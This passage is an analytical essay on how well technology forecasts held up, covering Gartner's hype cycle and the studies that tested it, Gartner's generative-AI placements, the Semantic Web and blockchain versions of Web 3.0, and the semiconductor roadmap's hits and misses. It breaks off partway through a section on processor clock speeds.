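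Gartner is less consistent about how long a technology takes to move through the cycle. Linden and Fenn gave five to eight years for a normal technology, two to four for a fast one and one or two decades for a slow one. Raskino said 10 to 30 years. Gartner now says it often takes three to five. Technology may have sped up, or the three accounts may describe different mixtures of technologies, but a client planning a budget would get very different advice from each.

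The order of the phases is mostly fixed by definition, since a trough is a fall from a peak and the slope is a climb out of the trough. The plateau is an exception because people can adopt a technology widely before any peak or without one, as they did with text messages. A useful test is to count how many technologies go through all of the phases.

### The case for the curve

Gartner's best evidence is a forecast it made before the dot-com crash. At a conference in Cannes, it presented a ten-year curve for e-business with a peak in 2000, a quick plunge, a slump from 2001 to 2004 and a slow recovery. Gartner expected traditional companies that had watched the newcomers fail to lead the recovery by combining shops with websites. E-Commerce Times' *Years of E-Commerce Boom Or Multi-Year Slump?* reported the forecast while the boom was still on. Its columnist liked the pattern but thought the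 slump was already over and the rebuilding under way.

Gartner's dates were much more accurate than the columnist's. The Nasdaq index peaked in March 2000 and had lost more than three-quarters of its value by October 2002. Gartner had made its prediction in public, with years attached, and rightly cites it as a notable success in text reproduced by CIO Wiki. But Gartner chose the example afterwards from a large number of charts, and according to the same E-Commerce Times column, Wall Street also expected technology shares to correct. The e-business chart was also unusual because it followed one topic through time, whereas most hype cycles show many technologies in a single year.

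Slow information is also a plausible explanation for the first half of the curve. Hashemi, Gallay and Hongler (2019), in *Opinion formation dynamics*, used a model to show that it can produce a peak and a collapse on its own. Opinions about a technology, all favourable at first, enter a shared pool, and the number in the pool represents the level of enthusiasm. A limited number of experts read the opinions, always taking the one that has waited longest. If it has waited less than a set time, the expert returns it to the pool as still favourable. If it has waited longer, information about the technology's faults has had time to reach it, and the expert discards it as sceptical.

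Suppose that five new opinions join a pool each month, that experts read ten a month in turn, and that an opinion turns sceptical once it has waited six months to be read. The experts discard sceptical opinions and return the rest to the pool, so at first it grows by five a month. After 12 months it holds 60 opinions, and the next to arrive will wait six months. The experts therefore read their first sceptical opinion in month 18, when the pool holds 90. They then discard ten opinions a month while five arrive, and the pool shrinks to 30 by month 30. Enthusiasm overshoots in this example because opinions wait so long to be read, even though the technology never changes.

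After month 30 the pool starts growing again and reaches a second peak in month 42, then a third two years later. Under these assumptions it never settles. Hashemi and colleagues deliberately left out improvements in the technology, so their model supports the peak, the trough and repeated phoenix-type hype, but does not support a plateau.

Gartner also sensibly advises companies not to buy a technology just because it is at the peak or drop one just because it is in the trough. Linden and Fenn told planners to use other tools, such as scorecards, to choose between technologies, and recommended the hype cycle mainly for explaining to colleagues why those choices might differ from press coverage. This use of the curve relies only on Fosdick's observation that publicity runs ahead of usefulness.

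### Four tests

Michael Mullany, an investor at Icon Ventures, looked for a retrospective of the hype cycle in 2016, found none and wrote one. His article, reprinted by Machine Learning Times as *8 Lessons from 20 Years of Hype Cycles* (2016), goes back to the first chart, from 1995. Object-oriented programming, a way of organising code, had since become so common that nobody remarked on it. "Emergent computing" had disappeared. Speech recognition, which looked nearly ready in 1995, took decades longer. Mullany counted more than 200 technologies across the full run of emerging-technology charts. According to TechRecipe's summary of his lessons, only a few, including cloud computing, 3D printing, natural-language search and electronic ink, developed roughly along the curve. Mullany concluded that the median technology does not follow the hype cycle. He thought people believe in it because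 they remember the technologies that succeeded and unconsciously remember past predictions as better than they were.

The charts also do not show every technology moving through the full cycle. Gerard points out that smartphones first appeared in 2006, already on the slope, with no earlier peak. A later count by CIO Wiki finds that around 65 of more than 250 technologies appeared for only one year. Mesh networking, in which devices relay data to each other, was on nine of the eleven charts after its first appearance and never got past the trough. Quantum computing was on the charts in the 2000s and remained about a decade away.

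The Economist repeated and extended Mullany's work in August 2024, using Gartner's placements and its own calculations. *Artificial intelligence is losing hype* reports that perhaps a fifth of breakthrough technologies go from innovation through excitement and despondency to widespread adoption, and that six in ten of those that enter the trough do not rise again.

Together, these two estimates imply that about half of all technologies enter the trough, since four in ten of those that enter it recover and those recoveries make up a fifth of all technologies. Linden and Fenn's "most" is therefore closer to half even for the boom and bust, and fewer than half of the technologies that enter the trough recover. Raskino's 40% fits these estimates well. If 40% of technologies reach the plateau and only 20% go through the full cycle, then about half of the successes skipped part of it. The comparison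 is rough because the two sets of data differ, but it agrees with The Economist's remark that plenty of technology becomes widely used without such ups and downs.

Both academic tests were also critical. Steinert and Leifer (2010), in *Scrutinizing Gartner's hype cycle approach*, traced how Gartner's energy and utilities reports treated 46 technologies from 2003 to 2009. They then checked three of these (tidal power, solar panels and a type of power station that turns coal into gas before burning it) against outside data. They counted news articles to measure visibility and search requests to measure interest, and compared the results with Gartner's method. They wrote that they "must strongly criticize" the approach, and asked Gartner to define a mathematical relationship for quantifying its placements. Dedehayir and Steinert (2016), in *The hype cycle model*, searched Gartner's own technology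 databases for evidence that hype cycles happen and found what they called "incongruences". They suggested looking for peaks, disappointments and recoveries within older models of how technologies mature, without assuming that all three occur together.

| Test | Material | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Steinert and Leifer | 46 energy technologies, 2003–2009; three checked against news and search counts | Strong criticism of the method |
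| Mullany | More than 200 emerging technologies over about 20 years | Only a few followed the curve |
| Dedehayir and Steinert | Gartner's technology databases | Gartner's reports did not fit together |
| The Economist | Gartner's placements plus its own calculations | About a fifth complete the cycle; six in ten stay in the trough |

All four results agree, but they are not fully independent. Steinert worked on both academic papers, and The Economist started from Mullany's work. Of the four tests, only Steinert and Leifer's compared the curve with a direct measure of hype, and that part covered three technologies in one slow-moving, heavily regulated industry.

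### What Gartner's placements can show

Mullany and The Economist had to treat Gartner's opinions as data. Ethan Mollick, a professor at the University of Pennsylvania, told The Economist that such "vibe-based" data permits few definite conclusions. The two studies disagree about particular technologies. Mullany's few successes include cloud computing and 3D printing. The Economist says that cloud computing rose in a fairly straight line, without euphoria or a bust, and lists 3D printing in the home among the booms that never came back. Raskino had told The Irish Times that cloud computing was at the very top of the peak. If these three can't agree whether cloud computing was ever overhyped, a count of completed cycles could easily be far off.

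Some of the errors make the curve look worse than it is. Technologies change their names, sometimes because the old name has a bad reputation. Raskino's example is software that companies rent over the internet, which suppliers first sold as "ASP" and later, with much more success, as "SaaS". A study that follows names would count one failure and one late arrival. Gartner's analysts may also drop a technology from the emerging-technologies chart to make room for others, since they show only a couple of dozen each year. If a cycle can last 10 to 30 years, some of the technologies that The Economist counted as stuck in 2024 may still recover.

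Other errors make the hype cycle look more accurate than it is. Gartner chooses which technologies to track, and tends to notice them once people are talking about them. The early phases therefore omit technologies that failed unnoticed or, like the smartphone before 2006, succeeded unnoticed, and these fit the curve worst.

Placements are better for checking whether Gartner's record is consistent with itself. Gartner's analysts believe in the pattern and have a commercial interest in it, so if their own placements seldom trace the full path, it is hard to argue that the path is typical. The placements don't show how much excitement there really was about tidal power in 2006, or whether a technology in the trough today is one of the four in ten that will recover. Promoters of a failing technology often ignore that last limit. Gerard notes that blockchain enthusiasts, whose Web3 boom had its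 own bust, like to invoke the hype cycle when prices are down and they have no evidence that a recovery will come.

### Generative AI, 2020 to 2026

Generative AI, which produces text, images or code, is the most closely watched technology that Gartner has placed on the hype cycle in recent years. Enough time has now passed to check Gartner's predictions about it.

| Year | Gartner's placement |
|---|---|
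| 2020 | Generative AI first appears on the emerging-technologies chart |
| 2023 | At the peak, with two to five years to go |
| 2024 | Past the peak and heading for the trough |
| 2025 | No longer the central focus; AI agents and AI-ready data at the peak |
| 2026 | Worries turn to reliability and returns; agentic AI at the peak |

In August 2023, nine months after ChatGPT came out, Gartner (2023) expected generative AI to bring "transformational benefit" within two to five years. Neowin's *Generative AI has reached the peak of inflated expectations* explains that the blue circle on the chart meant the technology would reach the plateau in that time, or between August 2025 and August 2028. The following June, Gartner's analysts wrote that generative AI had passed the peak and in most cases had yet to deliver the business value people expected (quoted in 404 Media's *Generative AI hype cycle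 is hitting trough of disillusionment*). By August 2024 it was sliding towards the trough, according to BigDATAwire's *GenAI Begins Journey Into Trough of Disillusionment* (2024).

Gartner's timing in 2024 matched the mood reasonably well. The share of American companies using AI to produce goods and services had fallen from 5.4% early that year to 4.8%, according to US Census Bureau figures in EM360Tech. The Economist's article, published in the same weeks, reported growing doubts among investors about the profits and among observers about the models. It suggested "easy come, easy go" as a better guide to AI's future than the hype cycle.

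The slump in adoption didn't last. By December 2026 a quarter of US businesses were using AI, according to Census figures in Fortune's *Goldman crunches the layoff math* (2026). Some of this fivefold rise may come from a broader survey question, since the 2024 figure covered only AI used in producing goods and services, but that is unlikely to explain all of it. OpenAI took in $10 billion in the third quarter of 2026, almost three times as much as a year earlier, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI revenue hits $10bn a quarter as its adjusted losses widen* (2026). Capability grew even faster. METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, rates tasks by how long they would take a skilled person and measures the length of task that a model completes half the time. Its *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (2026) puts this at up to 27 hours, compared with about one hour in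 March 2025.

The Economist was therefore wrong to suggest that AI adoption was fading, and its doubts about the models' limits look weaker now. Its doubts about profit have held up better. OpenAI's adjusted operating loss in that quarter was $10.9 billion, more than its revenue. In McKinsey's *The state of AI in 2026* (2026), the share of companies reporting any effect of AI on their operating profit was flat at 37%. None of this affects the article's estimate of how many technologies complete the cycle, since AI could be one of the four in ten that recover. The article's mistake was to draw a gloomy view of AI from that general rate when AI's capabilities were improving quickly.

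Gartner's record on the same events is mixed. Its estimate of two to five years may well turn out right. Linden and Fenn put the start of the plateau at about 30% of the target audience. If that audience is American business, the Census figure of a quarter is close, with more than a year and a half left, though that figure counts all AI and generative AI alone may be further off. If the timing holds, the symbol will have been right, but the curve will fit poorly because there was not much of a trough in between. Adoption dipped by about half a percentage point in 2024, and Gartner (2025) described AI investment as "remaining strong", as did Gartner (2026) in almost the same words. One could still argue that corporate customers were disappointed while investors were not, and the flat McKinsey figure would support that. But then the position on the chart depends on whose expectations Gartner's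 analysts had in mind.

Gartner did less well with AI agents. In August 2024 one of its analysts said current models "lack agency" and that agents would develop gradually. A year later Gartner called agents one of the two fastest-advancing technologies on its AI chart and put them at the peak, amid what it described as "speculative promises".

### What could refute a placement

Gartner still placed agents at the peak in 2026. Its *What the 2026 Hype Cycle for Agentic AI Reveals* reports that 17% of organisations had deployed them and more than 60% expected to within two years, the most aggressive adoption plans for any emerging technology in its survey. In 2003, Linden and Fenn had written that there is almost no adoption at the peak, and that adoption is often well below 5% even at the start of the slope of enlightenment. By those thresholds, agents would already be on the slope. Gartner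 replies, in effect, that most of these deployments are narrow and that fully autonomous agents are not ready for most business uses, which may be true but amounts to a new threshold. Keeping agents at the peak also implies that interest in them grew after their first year there, which suggests that the 2025 placement was early.

In 2024 Gartner moved cloud AI services, which are AI models that companies rent over the internet, back from the slope of enlightenment to the bottom of the trough of disillusionment, as THE Journal's *Cloud AI Slides to Rock Bottom in Gartner 'Hype Cycle'* (2024) reported. Either the earlier placement was a mistake or technologies can move backwards along the curve. Gartner doesn't have to decide which, because its method has no way to identify a placement as an error.

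The hype cycle is hard to test because its vertical axis shows how much value people believe a technology will have, which nobody can look up. Gartner's analysts estimate it from share prices, press mentions and clients' questions, and then agree on a position. Linden and Fenn explained that the analysts go mainly by the amount of hype early in the cycle and mainly by maturity and adoption later, so the height of the line changes meaning across the chart. Steinert and Leifer asked for a mathematical model to address this problem. Linden and Fenn also allowed one technology to hold very different positions on different charts. They placed speech recognition on the slope for call centres and in the trough for desktop computers, which is a fair description of 2003 but makes it even harder to show that any single position was wrong. Gartner's publications carry a disclaimer that they are opinions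 and "should not be construed as statements of fact".

Later events also do little to test the hype cycle, because Gartner has a name for each outcome. A technology is on the slope of enlightenment if interest recovers, a phoenix if interest recovers and collapses again, and a ghost or obsolete if interest never recovers. The remaining evidence is counts across many technologies, which so far are unfavourable to the hype cycle.

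Gartner's placements could be tested if it stated in advance what would prove them wrong. For example, it could say that a technology was not at its peak if press mentions, client enquiries and investment are all higher two years later. Gartner already has the data for such a rule. It could also publish how often its past estimates of years to the plateau were right.

Some of the claims Gartner publishes with the curve can be tested. *Hype Cycle for Artificial Intelligence, 2024* (2024) forecast that composite AI, which combines several AI techniques in one system, would be "the standard" within two years. That date has passed, but scoring the forecast requires deciding what counts as a standard. Gartner made a more precise forecast for agents, that companies will cancel more than 40% of agentic AI projects by the end of 2027 because of cost, unclear value or weak risk controls. A survey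 in early 2028 could prove this wrong, regardless of where agents are on the curve.

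## Web 1.0, Web 2.0 and two versions of Web 3.0

Version numbers come from software, where the company that releases version 3.0 decides what goes into it. No company decides what goes into the web, so anyone can announce its next version. Web 1.0 and Web 2.0 both existed before they had names. Only Web 3.0 was a forecast, and two groups used the name separately for very different technologies.

### Two names for the past

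Tim O'Reilly, whose conference popularised the term "Web 2.0", recalled in *Why it's too early to get excited about Web3* (2021) that he wrote his 2005 essay to explain why some internet companies had survived the dot-com crash and others hadn't. He listed the music-sharing service Napster as the Web 2.0 counterpart of mp3.com, but Napster had launched in 1999 and shut down in 2001, three years before the first Web 2.0 Conference.

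The two lists were loose even as descriptions. O'Reilly admitted that Napster and the file-sharing system BitTorrent weren't properly web applications. He also called two of his Web 1.0 examples, DoubleClick (advertising) and Akamai (content delivery), Web 2.0 pioneers. He wrote that the concept had a "gravitational core" but no hard boundary. It was clear enough for drawing business lessons, but not for dating the start of Web 2.0.

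The essay made forecasts, but none depended on the version number. O'Reilly expected control over data to replace control over software as the main source of market power, and by 2021 he was describing Google and Amazon as "huge new monopolies". Two years before the iPhone, he expected great change once phones and cars reported data as well as receiving it. His view that companies would be working against the web's strengths if they locked users in held up less well, since Apple and Facebook went on to do very well that way.

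### The Semantic Web

*The Semantic Web* (Berners-Lee, Hendler and Lassila, 2001) opens with a story about a brother and sister, Pete and Lucy, whose mother needs physiotherapy. Lucy asks her software agent, a program that acts on her behalf, to arrange it. The agent gets the prescription from the doctor's agent, looks for well-rated clinics within 20 miles that the mother's insurance covers, and matches their free appointments with the family's diaries. Pete dislikes the result because he would have to drive back across town in rush hour. His own agent searches again with stricter conditions and finds a closer clinic.

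Tim Berners-Lee, who had invented the web, and his co-authors thought agents could do all this if website owners published their data in a form that programs could read. Under a standard called RDF, each fact is a statement in three parts, such as "Dr Hartman", "works at" and "this clinic". Each part has a web address that fixes its meaning, so if two sites use the same address for "works at", a program can reliably combine their facts. If they use different terms, a shared document called an ontology can record that one site's "zip code" means the same as another's "postal code". An ontology can also hold rules that let a program work out, for example, that Cornell University is in New York State because it is in Ithaca and Ithaca is in New York State.

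None of this requires a program to understand English. Berners-Lee and colleagues wrote that the agents would not need artificial intelligence on the scale of HAL, the computer in *2001: A Space Odyssey*. They expected significant new functions "in the near future".

Their idea got its number five years later, from journalists and entrepreneurs. *A 'more revolutionary' Web* (2010), a repost of a news report from a 2006 web conference, said the work shown there "may end up being called Web 3.0", and noted that Berners-Lee shrugged at the term "Web 2.0". In November 2006, John Markoff of the New York Times applied the term "Web 3.0" to a group of start-ups working on the Semantic Web and similar ideas, in an article that Agosti (2006) reproduced in *A Spin-off of open access*. Until then, according to Technology Review (2007), people had used "3.0" for several other things, including widespread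 mobile broadband. After the article, Markoff's meaning dominated.

The standards were ready by then, but few people were using them. In 2006 Eric Miller, who had led the Semantic Web project at the web's standards body, the W3C, reviewed his goals and found he had met all of them except taking the technology mainstream. Shadbolt, Hall and Berners-Lee (2006) conceded in *The Semantic Web Revisited* that the idea "remains largely unrealized". Critics told Technology Review that busy people would never label their pages by hand, and that no ontology could settle the meaning of a word like "marriage", which differs between societies.

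### What website owners adopted

Part of the plan became mainstream because search engines gave site owners a reason to take part. In 2011 Google, Microsoft and Yahoo launched Schema.org, a shared vocabulary for labelling things such as products, reviews and businesses, and sites that used it could be displayed more prominently in search results. Brinkmann (2025) reported that structured data appeared on 5.7% of the web pages his project examined in 2010 and 51.25% of those it examined in October 2024. W3Techs (2026) finds that 52.9% of websites use JSON-LD, a way of writing RDF that is now the most common format for these labels.

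The most widely used of these labels mostly describe the structure of a page, such as its navigation trail or search box. *Google and Schema.org finally show how the web uses structured data* (2026), an analysis by the marketing trade site PPC Land of figures Google released in June 2026, counts 12 types of label on more than 10 million sites each. Publishing software like WordPress adds many of them automatically. About half of the 958 types appear on fewer than 1,000 sites. The label for a medical clinic appears on between 10,000 and 100,000 sites, and most of the detailed medical labels on fewer than 1,000, so an agent that relied on them would struggle to find a physiotherapist for Pete and Lucy's mother. The critics were right that people wouldn't add labels by hand, but they underestimated how many software would add automatically.

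Knowledge graphs, which are databases of people, places and things and the relations between them, also draw partly on the Semantic Web. Metaweb, one of the start-ups in Markoff's article, built one. Google bought the company in 2010 and used its data in the Knowledge Graph, which launched in 2012 and fills the fact boxes beside search results.

### Agents by another route

Markoff's example of a request Web 3.0 should be able to answer was for a warm place for a holiday, with a budget of $3,000 and an 11-year-old child. In 2006, answering it took hours of sifting through flights and hotels. A language-model agent can now search ordinary travel sites and produce a plan with prices. OpenAI's Operator, released in January 2025, could also fill in the forms and make bookings.

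Operator came more than 23 years after Berners-Lee and colleagues had written "in the near future", and it works in a way they had ruled out. They said that machines would comprehend labelled data, "not human speech and writings", but language models learned from human writing and mostly read pages meant for people. In 2006 Markoff had also described a rival camp that wanted to extract meaning from the web as it was. One of its leaders, Oren Etzioni of the University of Washington, called the text on the web "a tremendous resource". That camp's approach was much closer to what happened. The first Web 3.0 has partly arrived if it only requires an agent that runs errands, but not if it requires a web of data that such agents depend on.

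Agents in the Semantic Web design would have been able to prove their answers, which language models still cannot do. If a service told Lucy's agent that a clinic was in her insurance plan, the agent could ask for the chain of facts and rules behind the claim and check each step. *Semantic Web And Software Agents* (Pitkäranta and Hyvönen, 2025) points to current research that combines language models with explicit logic because the models sometimes invent details. Both kinds of agent face some of the same obstacles. For example, neither can book an appointment at a clinic that keeps its schedule on paper.

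Pitkäranta and Hyvönen also collected sixteen published charts of AI's booms and slumps to see how people remember the episode. None included the Semantic Web or software agents, and on the whole they showed 1995 to 2010 as an AI winter, although research on both topics was booming for part of that time. Leaving disappointing stages out of the history will make the next list of stages look more reliable than it should.

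### Web3 on blockchains

Gavin Wood, a co-founder of the Ethereum blockchain, reused the number in April 2014 for something else. Writing under his screen name, gavofyork (2014), in *ĐApps*, he called Web 3.0 the "post-Snowden" web, after Edward Snowden's disclosures the year before about mass surveillance by the US government. He thought no company or government deserved people's trust with their data, so the software should make trust unnecessary. The design had four parts:

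- File storage in which a file's address is a code calculated from its contents, so that anyone who downloads it can check that nobody has altered it.
- Encrypted messages between people who use pseudonyms.
- A blockchain, which is a ledger that many computers keep in step, for records and agreements that everyone must be able to rely on.
- A browser that ties the other three together.

Wood expected websites to adopt these parts gradually, and gave no dates.

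He did not mention users owning the web in his post, although ownership later became the main promise. Consensys, which builds software for Ethereum, describes the three stages in *What is Web3* as "read-only", "read-write" and "read-write-own". The venture investor Chris Dixon, who divides the web into the same three eras, wrote that tokens let users "own a piece of the internet". A token is an entry in the ledger that only the holder of a secret key can transfer. Owners control their tokens, but whether a token gives them anything outside the ledger depends on ordinary law. In 2021 a group called ConstitutionDAO pooled cryptocurrency to bid for a rare copy of the US constitution. O'Reilly pointed out that if it had won, a company set up by the organisers would have owned the document and the contributors would have had no legal stake in it.

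The vagueness of the term suited investors. Nic Carter, a venture capitalist who backs web3 start-ups, said in Kanebridge News' *Web3 Was Supposed To Save the Internet* in 2022 that there was "no definition, and that's deliberate". Founders could then claim to be building web3 when they weren't. Tokens also let investors sell within about two years, sometimes before the product was released, compared with five to seven years for an ordinary start-up. Twitter co-founder Jack Dorsey objected that the venture firms and their backers would own web3, and the software engineer Molly White called the idea of an egalitarian web3 "an enormous contradiction". Carter's account is more damaging than these criticisms because he was defending web3 at the time.

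### Money and users

Investors put a record $25 billion into crypto start-ups in 2021, according to Bank of America figures in Kanebridge News. In May 2022 Dixon's firm, a16z, announced a $4.5 billion fund for what he called "the golden era of web3". The boom ended within months. PPC Land reports Crunchbase's totals for the next two years and a later count from an unnamed provider.

| Period | Raised by crypto or web3 start-ups | Source of the count |
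|---|---|---|
| 2021 | $25 billion | Bank of America |
| 2022 | $26.6 billion | Crunchbase |
| 2023 | Under $7 billion | Crunchbase |
| First half of 2024 | About $3.8 billion | Unnamed |
| First half of 2025 | $2.1 billion | Unnamed |

The fall in 2023 is reliable because the figures for both years come from Crunchbase. The last two rows depend heavily on what counts as web3. In March 2025 the Abu Dhabi investment firm MGX put $2 billion into the crypto exchange Binance. The 2025 total covers 176 funding rounds and almost certainly excludes that investment, which would nearly double it.

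Blockchain companies had raised a lot of money under other labels before most people had heard of web3. Decentraland, a virtual world where users buy land as tokens, raised $26 million in a 2017 coin offering. But the web3 label probably helped attract large companies and present a speculative market as the next version of the web, which everybody already used.

Use was much smaller than the funding would suggest. In October 2022, when investors valued Decentraland and its rival The Sandbox at over $1 billion each, the analytics firm DappRadar counted 379 daily users of Decentraland and 616 of The Sandbox. The two companies claimed about 8,000 and 39,000. DappRadar counted only people who made a blockchain transaction, and visitors could walk around and chat without making one. The gap between the two counts suggests that most visitors had little use for the blockchain features that made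 these worlds web3. Even the companies' own figures were far below those of Roblox, a gaming platform without a blockchain that had 52 million daily users that year.

Consumer brands had a similar experience. By January 2024, 21 of the 50 largest fashion brands had launched NFTs, tokens that each stand for a unique item, but nine of the 21 had stopped at a single collection. Starbucks closed its NFT loyalty scheme in March 2024, and by the end of that year Nike had announced it was winding down the virtual-sneaker studio it had bought in 2021.

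### The defenders and the stablecoins

Wood told Kanebridge News in 2022 that web3 was where the internet had been in 1998 and might need another one or two hype cycles. O'Reilly, though sceptical of web3, similarly noted that Google Maps, the iPhone, Facebook and cloud computing didn't exist when the dot-com bubble burst. He also cited the economist Carlota Perez, who argues that bubbles pay for infrastructure that later businesses use. But he added that the companies that survived the dot-com crash had been making a lot of money and had millions of daily users. By Wood's comparison, 2026 corresponds to 2002, when Google, Amazon and eBay were already household names.

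The best candidates for survivors are the companies that issue stablecoins, tokens meant to keep a fixed value, usually one dollar. Stablecoins that relied on an algorithm to hold their price failed badly in May 2022, when the collapse of TerraUSD and a linked token wiped out $40 billion. Those backed by dollars and government bonds also fell in total value until about the autumn of 2023, then grew to new highs. All stablecoins in circulation were worth roughly $5 billion at the start of 2020, $130 billion at the end of 2023 and more than $300 billion by October 2025, so more than half of the growth came after funding for web3 start-ups had collapsed. In July 2025 the United States passed a law to regulate the issuers.

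O'Reilly had proposed a test of whether crypto was a better way to pay than the alternatives, and he named the payments company Stripe as well placed to judge. In October 2024 Stripe agreed to pay $1.1 billion for Bridge, a start-up that helps businesses use stablecoins. The deal is decent evidence that web3 produced something useful, although much stablecoin use is still for trading other crypto assets. Web3 has had no comparable success in social media or online identity.

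Stablecoins only partly support Wood's forecast. Users can trade them without a bank, but mostly do so to hold a claim on US dollars. They also have to trust a company such as Tether or Circle to hold the reserves, and that company can freeze their tokens. Kanebridge News guessed in 2022 that existing companies would absorb the useful parts, creating a "Web2.5", and that has been a better forecast than Wood's, at least for payments.

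### What the numbers left out

Both versions of Web 3.0 were meant to work without a central owner. Berners-Lee and colleagues wanted people to publish more of their data in a form that any machine could read, whereas Wood wanted people to encrypt their data and reveal as little as possible. A publisher who decided in 2015 to prepare for Web 3.0 would have had to choose between the two without any guidance from the version number. In July 2023, when there was still no agreement on what Web 3.0 had been, the European Commission published a strategy for "Web 4.0", which combined AI, connected devices, blockchains and virtual worlds.

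Two of the largest changes of these years never got a version number. Smartphones moved much of people's time online from websites to apps, and Apple and Google could approve or reject those apps. Whoever proposed mobile broadband as "3.0" before Markoff's article came close to predicting this, but the label went to the Semantic Web a few months before the iPhone went on sale.

Generative AI arrived during the era that Dixon had assigned to web3, which he dated from around 2020. The start-ups Markoff described had hoped for systems that could reason like people, but the researchers and entrepreneurs he interviewed thought complete artificial intelligence was unlikely to come soon, if ever. Investors put $124.3 billion into AI companies in 2024, according to McKinsey figures in PPC Land, more than four times what web3 start-ups had raised in their best year.

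## The semiconductor roadmap and the mobile generations

Chip makers and mobile operators have worked for decades to shared schedules that give a year and a number for each step, unlike Web 3.0, which nobody had to deliver. They have kept to those schedules far better than carmakers kept their promises about self-driving. The targets they missed help to show what made the schedules work.

### Moore's two forecasts

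Gordon Moore, head of research at the chip maker Fairchild Semiconductor, based his forecast in *Cramming More Components onto Integrated Circuits* (1965) on cost. Adding components to a chip makes each one cheaper, until defects begin to spoil too many chips. The number of components per chip that gave the lowest cost per component was about 50 at the time and had been doubling every year. Moore saw no reason for that rate to change for at least ten years, which would bring the number to 65,000 by 1975.

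The Computer History Museum's *1965* reports that this prediction came true, especially for memory chips. In *Progress in Digital Integrated Electronics* (1975), Moore traced the roughly 65,000-fold growth in complexity since 1959 to three sources. Larger chips accounted for a factor of 20, finer lines for a factor of 32, and cleverer packing of components for the remaining factor of about 100. Moore thought designers could gain at most another factor of four from packing. Larger chips and finer lines alone would have increased complexity 640-fold, which is a little over nine doublings in 16 years, or one every 1.7 years. He expected the pace to slow to a doubling about every two years by 1980.

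His second forecast has held for much longer than his first. Intel's 4004 processor of 1971 had 2,300 transistors, and each of the two pieces of silicon in Nvidia's Blackwell chip of 2024 has 104 billion. That is about 25 doublings in 53 years, or one every 25 months. Part of the growth came from larger chips, though, as transistors per square millimetre doubled only about every 2.7 years.

Mollick (2006) remarks that Moore's law has a reputation for steadiness even though Moore revised it after ten years. The industry's roadmap later used a third version, with a doubling every 18 months. A claim that Moore's law held is therefore ambiguous unless it specifies the version.

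### How firms used the tables

Moore's forecasts became a shared schedule in 1992, when he chaired the committee behind the first full American roadmap. It set out requirements for five generations of chips up to 2007 (Spencer and Seidel, *International Technology Roadmaps*, 2004). For the 1994 edition, the committee assumed that complexity would keep quadrupling every three years. Many experts doubted that this rate would last, but nobody could agree on a slower one.

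In the 2001 edition of the ITRS, the international roadmap that followed, a coordinating committee first filled in the top rows of the tables. The most important was the half-pitch of memory chips, half the distance between neighbouring lines in their tightest pattern. The committee put it at 65 nanometres (nm, billionths of a metre) for 2007. Twelve working groups then calculated what their parts of the process would have to do by that year. For lithography, the step that prints patterns on silicon with light, a 65 nm half-pitch meant aligning each layer to within 23 nm of the one below. If the committee brought a date in the top rows forward by a year, the rows that depended on it moved too.

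Coloured cells in the roadmap's tables showed how ready the industry was. White meant that engineers had a solution and were refining it, yellow meant that they knew of one, and red meant that nobody knew of one. A run of red cells became known as the "Red Brick Wall". The 1999 roadmap projected that the industry could hit the wall by 2005, and the 2001 roadmap moved the date up to 2003. Chip makers got past it, but the warning had shown researchers where to work.

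The ITRS also defined in advance when a generation counted as in production, which was when two companies were each making 10,000 parts a month. Equipment and materials suppliers made up more than a fifth of the 839 experts who worked on the 2001 edition. They had good reason to take part, because a chip factory needs its printing, etching and polishing machines to be ready for a new feature size at about the same time, and a supplier that is three years early has no customers.

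Spencer and Seidel report that many organisations used the roadmap to set development plans and rank investments, and that the US government used it when funding research. It also became the strategic plan of SEMATECH, a research consortium of the government and chip companies. Both men worked there, so they had reason to think well of the roadmap, but it clearly had a practical use because it set the consortium's programmes.

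The last ITRS came out in 2016. Since May of that year, the engineers' association IEEE has sponsored its successor, the International Roadmap for Devices and Systems (IRDS). IEEE published the latest update in 2025.

### Hits and misses

| Forecast | Published | Expected | Outcome | Error in years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 130 nm half-pitch | 1994 | 2004 | 2001 | −3 |
| 22 nm half-pitch | 2001 | 2016 | 18 nm by 2018 | About 0 |
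| 16-gigabit memory chip | 1992 | 2007 | 2016 | +9 |
| 18 nm transistor gate | 2001 | 2010 | Still 20 nm in 2018 | More than +8 |
| 11.5 GHz processor | 2001 | 2010 | 3 to 4 GHz | Never |
| Extreme ultraviolet lithography | 2001 | 2007 at the earliest | About 2018 | About +11 |
| Pilot line for 450 mm wafers | 2008 | 2012 | Abandoned in 2016 | Never |

The half-pitch forecasts did best. The 1994 roadmap allowed three years for each step, but in the late 1990s the industry took only two. The 2001 roadmap forecast a return to three. Kahng (2002), who had chaired the group on chip design, added in *ITRS-2001 Overview*, "so we have said before", but this time the forecast was right. The 2001 table ended in 2016. At the same pace, an 18 nm half-pitch would have followed around the end of 2017, and IRDS's *Lithography* (2020) gives 18 nm for memory chips in production in 2018.

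Forecasts of memory chip capacity were much further off. Samsung announced a 16-gigabit chip in 2016, nine years later than forecast. The 1994 table forecast 64 gigabits for 2010, but by 2023 Samsung's largest chip was 32 gigabits. Much of the error came from assuming that chips would become much larger. The 1992 table forecast memory chips of 1,000 square millimetres by 2007, but manufacturers kept them to roughly a tenth of that because small chips are cheaper to make. The forecast of bits per square millimetre was therefore much more accurate than the forecast of bits per chip.

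The insulating layer inside transistors had become so thin that current leaked through it. The 2001 ITRS forecast that manufacturers would switch to a new material first in low-power chips for portable devices, around 2005, and in fast processors in 2007 or later. The order was largely reversed, with Intel putting the new insulator into its fast processors in 2007 and most phone chips getting it several years later. The same edition suggested that transistors with a raised, fin-shaped channel might enter production by about 2007, but Intel introduced them in 2011. *Semiconductor Crises and Roadmaps Rescues* (Gargini, 2023) says that the industry introduced these changes as the ITRS had scheduled. That is a generous assessment from the chair of the IRDS, though a four-year error is still smaller than many of those in the table.

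### Why clock speeds stalled

Short-range forecasts of clock speed, the number of steps a processor takes each second, were good. The 1999 roadmap forecast 2.1 GHz (2.1 billion steps a second) for 2001, and manufacturers were reaching it that summer, according to Design & Reuse's *Processor technology pace may slightly accelerate in 2001 technology roadmap* (2001). The 2001 edition forecast 6.7 GHz for 2007 and 28.8 GHz for 2016. *Limits on Fundamental Limits to Computation* (2014) contrasts an early forecast of 10 GHz for the 45 nm generation with the 3 to 4 GHz that manufacturers achieved.

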